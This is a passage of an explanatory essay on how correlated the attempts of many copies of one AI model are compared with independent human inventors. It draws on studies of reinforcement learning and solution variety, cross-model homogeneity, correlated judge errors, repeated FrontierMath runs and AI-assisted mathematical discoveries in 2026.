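On harder mathematics with a 1.5B reasoning model, GRPO also raised average pass@32, from 77.4% to 78.0%, and evolution strategies raised it to 78.9%. GRPO therefore doesn't always cause a loss at large k, at least up to 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues didn't test more attempts than that, and in several of the earlier experiments the curves crossed only beyond 32.

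The difference may be partly because GRPO samples every attempt from the same model, whereas evolution strategies sample from many slightly different ones. The inequality that favoured varied prompts then also applies to varied weights. Evolution strategies still average the variants into one set of weights for the operator to copy, so any benefit has to remain after the averaging.

### Losing errors, wording or methods

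Pass@k can't show whether a model still has several ways to solve a problem. A model that once had five working methods and now has one will still get a perfect score if that method is reliable. Token entropy can't show this either, because it falls whether the model stops making mistakes, settles on standard wording or drops a good method.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* distinguishes successful learning from mode collapse, and it also separates method from wording. It sorts successful solutions with valid reasoning by their core method, so solutions that share a method differ only in wording and detail. An operator loses little if a model standardises its wording, because only the loss of distinct methods reduces what a group of copies can try.

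The paper covers Qwen2.5 models at 3B and 7B, trained with six versions of RLVR. In every trained model, failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones, so removing failures lowers entropy even if the model keeps every solution method it had.

The paper measures the variety of methods by computing their entropy H among valid solutions and converting it to e^H, the equivalent number of equally common methods. This number fell after training for every model with a usable result. The 3B models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their original number, and the 7B models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. With GRPO, the 3B model kept 94.2% and the 7B model kept 89.6%.

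Those losses are modest. If a problem has two equally common methods and training shifts them to 80% and 20%, the equivalent number falls from 2 to 1.65, which is 82% of the original. A hundred copies would still include about 20 that used the rarer method. But the models trained for only one pass through 8,000 problems, and the overtraining results suggest that further passes would cause larger losses. The experiment also used only one model family and one run per training method.

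Models that kept more methods tended to have a higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 among six 3B models and 1.0 among five 7B models. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that variety helps when a model gets many attempts. Ranking the models by single-attempt accuracy gave a different order, so a developer who selects models by that score could discard variety without noticing.

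### From small open models to frontier models

All these experiments used models of 32B or smaller, and several of the replies to Yue and colleagues used none larger than 7B or 8B. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of RLVR. Most of the training was also short and used problems with one checkable answer. Frontier developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning, much of it on long tasks with tools. The nine-point gap on Minerva therefore can't be used to estimate the gap for a frontier model.

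The mechanisms probably apply to larger models better than the exact numbers do. At any model size, GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails, and a small sample can lead training to favor one of several equally good methods by chance. But developers can use larger groups, stop training earlier, choose problems of suitable difficulty or add solutions from another model, and the experiments suggest that each can help. Outsiders can't tell which of these steps developers took for a given frontier model.

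The claim that a base model sets the upper limit is the least likely to carry over in any useful sense. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. With 200 steps, the base model succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts and the trained model 13% of the time. Strictly speaking, the solution was always within the base model's range, but no operator could have sampled enough to find it. On long problems, making good steps more reliable can therefore matter far more than losing some alternatives.

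Alternative methods matter again when the reliable method is wrong for the problem. Additional copies of the trained model would mostly repeat that method, and the base model might be too unreliable to complete any other. Researchers can't learn from short competition problems how often this happens in research. Repeated runs on harder sets such as FrontierMath can measure what a finished model can solve, but not what it could solve before RLVR. To measure the difference, a developer would have to test versions of a frontier model from before and after RLVR on the same long problems and count the distinct methods that worked.

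## How independent human inventors and different models are

Human inventors' attempts are also correlated, so copies of one model should be compared with real people as well as with perfectly independent inventors. Comparing the copies with different models shows how much of the copies' similarity comes from sharing weights.

### Discoveries made more than once

Darwin and Wallace were one case of many. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, both developed calculus. They argued that inventions grow out of what a society already has, so once there are boats and steam engines, somebody will build a steamboat.

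Another sociologist, Merton (1961), went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes this line, gives his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) writes that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

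In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce much the same record. If N people each have a small, independent chance p of making a certain discovery, the number who make it approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = Np:

P(exactly k people make it) = e^(−m) m^k / k!.

Simonton found that the recorded numbers of double, triple and quadruple discoveries fit well with a model in which slightly fewer than one person, on average, makes each possible discovery. If the average is 0.8, nobody makes 45% of the possible discoveries, one person makes 36%, two people make 14%, and three or more make 5%. Discoveries made once would then outnumber multiples by almost two to one, which is awkward for Merton's thesis. Real lists contain more sixfold and eightfold discoveries than this model predicts, probably because some discoveries are more likely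 than others to be made at a given time.

Independent inventors would produce multiples too, so multiples don't prove that inventors are correlated. They do show that shared knowledge can make an idea likely for many people at about the same time. The chance of inventing a steamboat was practically zero for everyone in 1600, but not two centuries later. The part of p that depends on shared knowledge is common to all inventors, as it is to all copies.

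We can't use these lists of multiples to find out how often inventors fail together, because historians mostly record successes, not who tried each problem and failed. If there were a thousand more possible discoveries that every inventor missed for the same reason, inventors' failures would be much more correlated, but the lists would stay the same. For decades, for example, nearly everyone dismissed bacteria as a cause of ulcers. The lists also leave out some discoveries that would have become multiples, because people usually drop a problem once they hear of a published solution.

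### People and models on the same tasks

In an experiment, researchers can collect every attempt, including the bad ones. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company. In the first test, participants listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork. In the second, they started from a given word and kept writing the next word that came to mind. In the third, they named ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

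Individually, the models were about as original as the people, with slightly higher average scores on two tests and a slightly lower one on the third. The table shows each group's variety, measured as one minus the average embedding similarity between participants.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
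| Chains of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Counting only one-word answers halves the gap on the first test, so answer format may explain much of it. The gaps on the other two tests are harder to explain this way because everyone answered in single words. A prompt that demanded bold ideas and offered the model $200 for the highest score raised the models' variety on the first test to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with humans. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same overall conclusion.

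Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, ran a simpler test that needs no embeddings. It asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. Psychologists had earlier recorded people's first answers for 20 of the categories, and 31% of people said oak. Parikh then gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models gave the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers, and the people 8.9, on the entropy-based measure used earlier for kinds of idea.

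The models' answers were less concentrated than the people's in two of the 20 categories. The difference was tiny in one category. The other was countries, where 66% of the people named the United States. They were American students, so they shared a reason to think of it first. How independent a group is depends on who is in it, and inventors trained in the same few departments may be more like these students than like people in general.

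### A simulated population of writers

Those two studies compared people with different models, while Dong and Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared people with copies of one model that had been given personas. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), they recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors, such as one for the most boring class they had ever sat through. One group worked alone, another first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors and used GPT-4o only to help explain them.

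Dong and Yakura then built a persona for each writer from a questionnaire covering age, education, income, politics and other traits. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b each played every persona. The researchers measured variety by comparing each metaphor's embedding with the average embedding of the others on the same topic.

Every simulated population was less varied than every human group. The most varied, from Claude, had 75.3% of the variety of the people who worked alone. Claude's figure rose to about 80% when personas of writers who had used another language wrote in that language and then translated their work. Higher temperatures increased variety in GPT-4o mini and Qwen up to a limit. Only GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit, at temperature 2.0, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

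This result seems to contradict the 99-person ideation study, in which copies with ordinary personas covered as many combinations of categories as people did. However, the studies used different measures, and people may score higher on embedding measures because their wording varies. The personas also differed, and an ink chemist suggests a subject, whereas an age and an income bracket suggest very little. The metaphor task also favoured people, who could remember a real class or messy room. The study compares only variety, because nobody rated the simulated metaphors for quality.

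Writers who saw GPT-4o's suggestions produced more similar metaphors than those who worked alone, though their metaphors still varied more than any simulation's. Human inventors can thus lose some of their independence by consulting the same model. Among writers who worked alone, non-native speakers produced somewhat more varied metaphors than native speakers, and raters found the two groups' metaphors about equally good.

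### Twelve models and a hundred papers

If identical weights were the main cause of sameness, different models should give clearly different answers. The Artificial Hivemind measurements had already cast doubt on whether different models' answers differ that much for everyday requests. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on scientific hypotheses, which are closer to invention, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

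They used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 recent papers. Fifty papers were about AI for materials science and 52 about biology. Each model read each paper and proposed a new, testable hypothesis that went beyond it, ten times over. The researchers embedded the hypotheses and averaged the similarity of pairs:

| Pair of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
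|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Two models from one company, same paper | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another model from the same company lowered the similarity by 0.05 or 0.06, and switching to a model from a different company lowered it by only another 0.02.

Bisht and colleagues also estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten, based on how similar they were. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Ten from ten different models counted as 3.6 and 3.1, a gain of about a fifth to a quarter. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers counted as only 6.5 and 7.4, so these scores aren't literal counts of ideas.

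It is less certain that the 12 models proposed the same hypotheses. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. Their requests were of a different kind, but a score of 0.64 is clearly compatible with two different hypotheses. The instructions also narrowed the choice, since each hypothesis had to address a gap identified in the paper. No scientists did the task, and a dozen of them might have picked the same gap too. The test is better evidence that changing models makes a small difference than that all the models generate the same ideas.

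### Nine judges

Similar ideas don't necessarily lead to similar mistakes, so it helps to measure errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct.

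The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. By the effective-number formula, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Two other sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen if they were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

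The two pairs of judges from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same three sets, based on ten human labels per item. That comparison favours people, because the majority's label defined the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counted as correct and any model that disagreed was marked wrong. Some of the human independence may also be noise from careless labelling.

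*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are less informative about the models than the judges' figures, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

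### Why different models resemble one another

One likely cause is shared training data. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says that commercial models have all learned from the same dataset, "the entirety of the internet", and have the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also cites large, overlapping collections of web pages, such as those drawn from the Common Crawl archive, and the shared objective of predicting the next token.

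Base models provide some evidence for this because they haven't had the later training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, prompted three base models from different developers to write metaphors as a helpful assistant would. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen mostly compared it to a thief. Pretraining on similar text seems to produce many of the same favourite metaphors, but not all of them.

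Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' favourite answers. Parikh found only 14 of the 96 categories in which the models' top answer was the most frequently used word of all the answers given. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet 92% of the vegetables named were carrots. Something about how people use these words, or how models learn them, must also matter.

Similar tuning may also make different models alike. Fortier and colleagues tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics, and it came to strongly favour particular metaphors for most of the topics they tested. They then added one example for each topic. If the example used the metaphor the model already favoured, that metaphor rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. If the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers, and such an example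 had to be repeated five to seven times before the model used its metaphor. This suggests that tuning mainly strengthens preferences from pretraining. If so, two companies could end up with similar models even if their tuning examples had little in common.

Later training can still add a favourite or remove one. Asked to pick any word, the models in Parikh's census chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The base version of one OLMo model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning the model chose it in 14% of attempts. Later training can also make models less alike. Of two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining, one was fairly conventional and the other was the third most unusual of the 105 models in the census.

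Models may also learn favourites from one another, since developers often train on text that other models wrote. "Serendipity" may have spread this way. In OLMo's tuning data, an artificial random-word tool returns it more often than any other word, but this is only weak evidence because the word appears in just 395 of 2.15 million examples. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model picked up another model's tendency solely from number sequences the other had written. That effect seems to require both models to start from the same base, so it probably explains little about models from rival companies.

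Models from different providers seem to be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The analysis can't separate the effects of shared data, shared techniques and imitation. To do that, somebody would have to train otherwise identical models on deliberately different text, which none of these studies did.

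### What a mixture of models recovers

On these measures, replacing copies of one model with different current models adds some independence, but most of the similarity remains, so identical weights are only part of the reason copies are alike.

Even partial independence can be valuable when only the best attempt counts. Suppose the correlation in idea quality is 0.9 between two copies of one model and 0.4 between two different models, the latter being about the same as the correlation between the judges' errors. By the earlier formula for normal scores, the best of a thousand copies is expected to be 1.02 standard deviations above the mean. The expected figure is 1.19 for the best of ten different models with one attempt each, and 1.54 for the best of ten independent inventors. Ten models would therefore beat a thousand copies of one model, but would do only about as well as five independent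 inventors.

This assumes that the ten models are equally good and that ideas correlate as judgments do. In practice, the tenth-best model may be so much weaker that its different approach doesn't make up for it. But the strongest models may add the least variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models on one leaderboard, found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate.

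## Whether correlated attempts still make discoveries

If a computer can check the results, one success is enough, no matter how many other copies fail in the same way. Similar copies will therefore discover little only if they share a tiny chance of success on most of the problems people care about.

### Fewer problems, but a better chance on each

Suppose that a model has a 0.005 chance per attempt on 30% of a set of open problems and no chance on the rest. A group of independent inventors has no shared gaps but is much weaker. On every problem, an inventor picked at random succeeds with probability 0.0001. After N attempts at each problem, the copies' expected share of solved problems is

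0.3 × (1 − 0.995^N),

and the inventors' is

1 − 0.9999^N.

| Attempts per problem | Copies | Independent inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 12% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The inventors overtake the copies at about 3,600 attempts per problem, and probably few open problems have had that many people working seriously on them.

The correlation still greatly reduces the number of problems the copies solve. The copies' average chance over all the problems is 0.0015, and independent inventors with that average would have solved 78% of them after 1,000 attempts. The copies beat the weaker inventors at that point only because their average chance is 15 times as high. The effective numbers in earlier sections leave out this advantage, because they compare copies with inventors of equal ability.

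### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by mathematicians, with answers that are very hard to guess, such as large integers. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the benchmark, reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of these problems. The share of problems solved at least once (pass@k) rose from 29% with one run to 35% with two, 39% with four, 43% with eight, 45% with sixteen and 46% with all thirty-two. The first doubling added six percentage points and the last added one. The 32 runs together solved about as many problems as 1.8 independent attempts would if each had a 29% chance on every problem. That figure is low partly because some problems would be hard for anyone.

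Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50% with further runs. As a check, it picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and every run failed. This rules out a high chance of success per attempt on most of these problems, but not a small one. If each attempt had a 0.005 chance of success, as in the example above, all 132 attempts at a problem would fail about half the time.

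Adding other models moderately increased the number of problems solved. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs in six groups, which together solved 165 problems (57%). Of these, 140 were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, which Epoch AI attributes to web search, which no other group had. Access to new information may therefore have helped more than switching between models.

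Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 70% for the models of the time by adding seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for all the others. Eight months later, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 87%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

However, Epoch AI had revised the benchmark in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision corrected 123 problems in this part of the benchmark and removed five. The models of 2025 had failed on 125 problems, and many of these may be among the problems that were corrected or removed. In the results, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that no copy can solve, because correct attempts are marked as failures.

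Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, allows a firmer comparison. By October 2025, all models together had solved nine of its 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised tier, or about 36 of 41 private problems. The revision had corrected at most 12 of these problems, so Fable 5 solved at least 24 that had not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of the same name.

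More copies of the older models might have solved some of these too. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs but eight different problems across the two, so repeating the run still added solutions. On the easier tiers, though, 16 extra runs of GPT-5 added only 1.5 points. After a few dozen runs, an operator probably gains more from waiting for a newer model than from running more copies of the old one. Nothing suggests that the newer models scored higher because their copies varied more, and breadth of search was also unrelated to the scores of the research agents discussed earlier.

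### One success in eleven attempts

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote one of the Tier 4 problems and examined how a frontier model had tackled it. His report *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, produced with Claude Code, compares eleven isolated attempts under identical conditions. The official solution has seven steps and ends in a large integer, and one of the eleven attempts got it right.

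The attempts were correlated. All eleven began with the same three moves, which took up 20% to 30% of their tokens, and then branched into five broad strategies. Their mistakes were similar too. Three attempts guessed a number that was 6.4% to 6.8% too high, and two answered zero because of the same conceptual error.

The ten failed attempts together completed only four of the solution's seven steps and made partial progress on the other three. Only one of them made any progress on the last step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the calculation. Combining the ten would still have left a lot of work to do, but one more attempt from the same weights solved the whole problem.

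If the true chance of success is one in eleven, 32 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. But the one-in-eleven estimate comes from very few attempts, so the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%.

In the successful attempt, the model called its answer "our best guess", and it sounded uncertain in the failed attempts as well. Without the answer key, an operator couldn't have relied on the model's confidence to pick the correct answer.

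### Do separate runs find the same proof?

A proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, removes that difficulty even when nobody knows the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none.

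They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and compared the successful arguments:

| Subject of the conjecture | Successful attempts | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | 1 |
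| How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five at each, and every attempt failed. With all 61 conjectures weighted equally, an attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. But if one attempt at a conjecture succeeded, another attempt at the same conjecture succeeded about 68% of the time. This gives an intraclass correlation ρ of about 0.67. The estimate is rough because the budgets and the agent's setup varied, and it partly reflects differences in how hard the conjectures are for anyone.

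So whether Astra succeeded depended mostly on the conjecture, but its successful attempts didn't always use the same proof. Its 12 successes on the three conjectures it settled more than once used seven different arguments. This variety helped with the conjecture about prime factors, where Astra had to show that the number of different primes dividing the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers grows faster than log n. Its three proofs showed that this number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2) respectively, so the extra runs produced a stronger theorem.

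Adamczewski and Bloom based these counts on a first, superficial look, and they say that judging whether two proofs are really different is subtle. The proofs also varied on the two conjectures that Astra settled every time, where an operator needs variety least. On the third, which Astra settled in only two of four attempts, both successes used essentially the same argument. Three conjectures are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if only one route to solving a hard problem works for a model.

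All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and settled three more conjectures than the original run, which cost about $20,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number settled by anyone had risen from five to 17 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which used an internal model. As on FrontierMath, a new model seems to have achieved more than repeated attempts with an older one, although OpenAI's budget and setup may also have differed.

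### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

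The construction uses algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to the problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, who wrote a simplified version of the proof, trace its crucial ideas to earlier authors. The model's contribution was therefore largely recombination, one of the three sources of invention in the theory of the collective brain. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers in which other people build on the construction, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture for real numbers.

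Human mathematicians also shared a bias. Most believed Erdős was right, so few looked for a counterexample. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can try all known methods and keep going for longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. This is a strong reply to the worry that copies are too similar to make discoveries, because to find something new to humanity they need to differ from the people who have already tried, which they can do even if they hardly differ from one another.

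OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and only afterwards measured how often its models succeed on this one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes a conversation in which an older model, the public ChatGPT 5.5, reached the same result with help. The user told it that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one. Mentioning the disproof was a large hint, because it revealed which side of the question was right. Still, the conversation suggests that the older model could find the idea, but that ordinary prompts rarely led to it.

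The next famous case was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check the counterexample with routine algebra, however many attempts failed before it.

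Records of those failed attempts are rare. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and add that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the ten results it published in August would have cost about $2,000. That suggests the successes didn't need an enormous number of copies, but it isn't clear whether the figure includes failed attempts.

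Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, according to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The result shows that many connected copies can solve a famous problem, but we can't use it to estimate how many independent inventors they were equivalent to.

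Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on the same problem as OpenAI, but the two efforts weren't fully separate, so they aren't a clean test of whether separate efforts find the same proof. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's method for the full problem was similar to the pair's. For a preliminary problem about the Euler equations, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the company's model had used totally different means. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, and Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. OpenAI says that it began after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern the pair's work, and the conversation with ChatGPT 5.5 shows that even a rumour of success is useful information.

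### One agent per problem

Most results in OpenAI's October release, which settled many of the Erdős conjectures, came from the much simpler method of giving a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted, or 9% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

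Spreading copies over many problems avoids most of the loss from correlation. If every copy works on a different problem, the expected number of solutions is the sum of the copies' chances of success, whether or not the copies are correlated. In the example at the start of this section, 1,000 copies working on 1,000 different problems would solve 1.5 of them on average, compared with 0.3 if all 1,000 worked on one problem picked at random. Correlation still makes the total less predictable, since a shared weakness can affect many problems at once.

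*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of 100 prominent open problems as solved within a few months by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Counterexamples made up only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, about a fifth, by Leech and colleagues' count.

These results show that similar copies can produce something new, since no solution to these problems was available for the models to repeat. It is harder to judge how new the underlying ideas are. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from a new idea.

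We can learn much less about independence from the results. Leech and colleagues point out that, for the October release, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether a second run would have found the same proof, a different one or none. Repeated runs on the roughly 3,600 problems without a result would be even more informative, because they could help show whether the model has a small chance of solving most of them or a gap that every copy shares.

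Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and people had already chosen the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. Copies that chose their own questions might mostly choose the same few, as Anthropic's agents did when asked to create something impressive.
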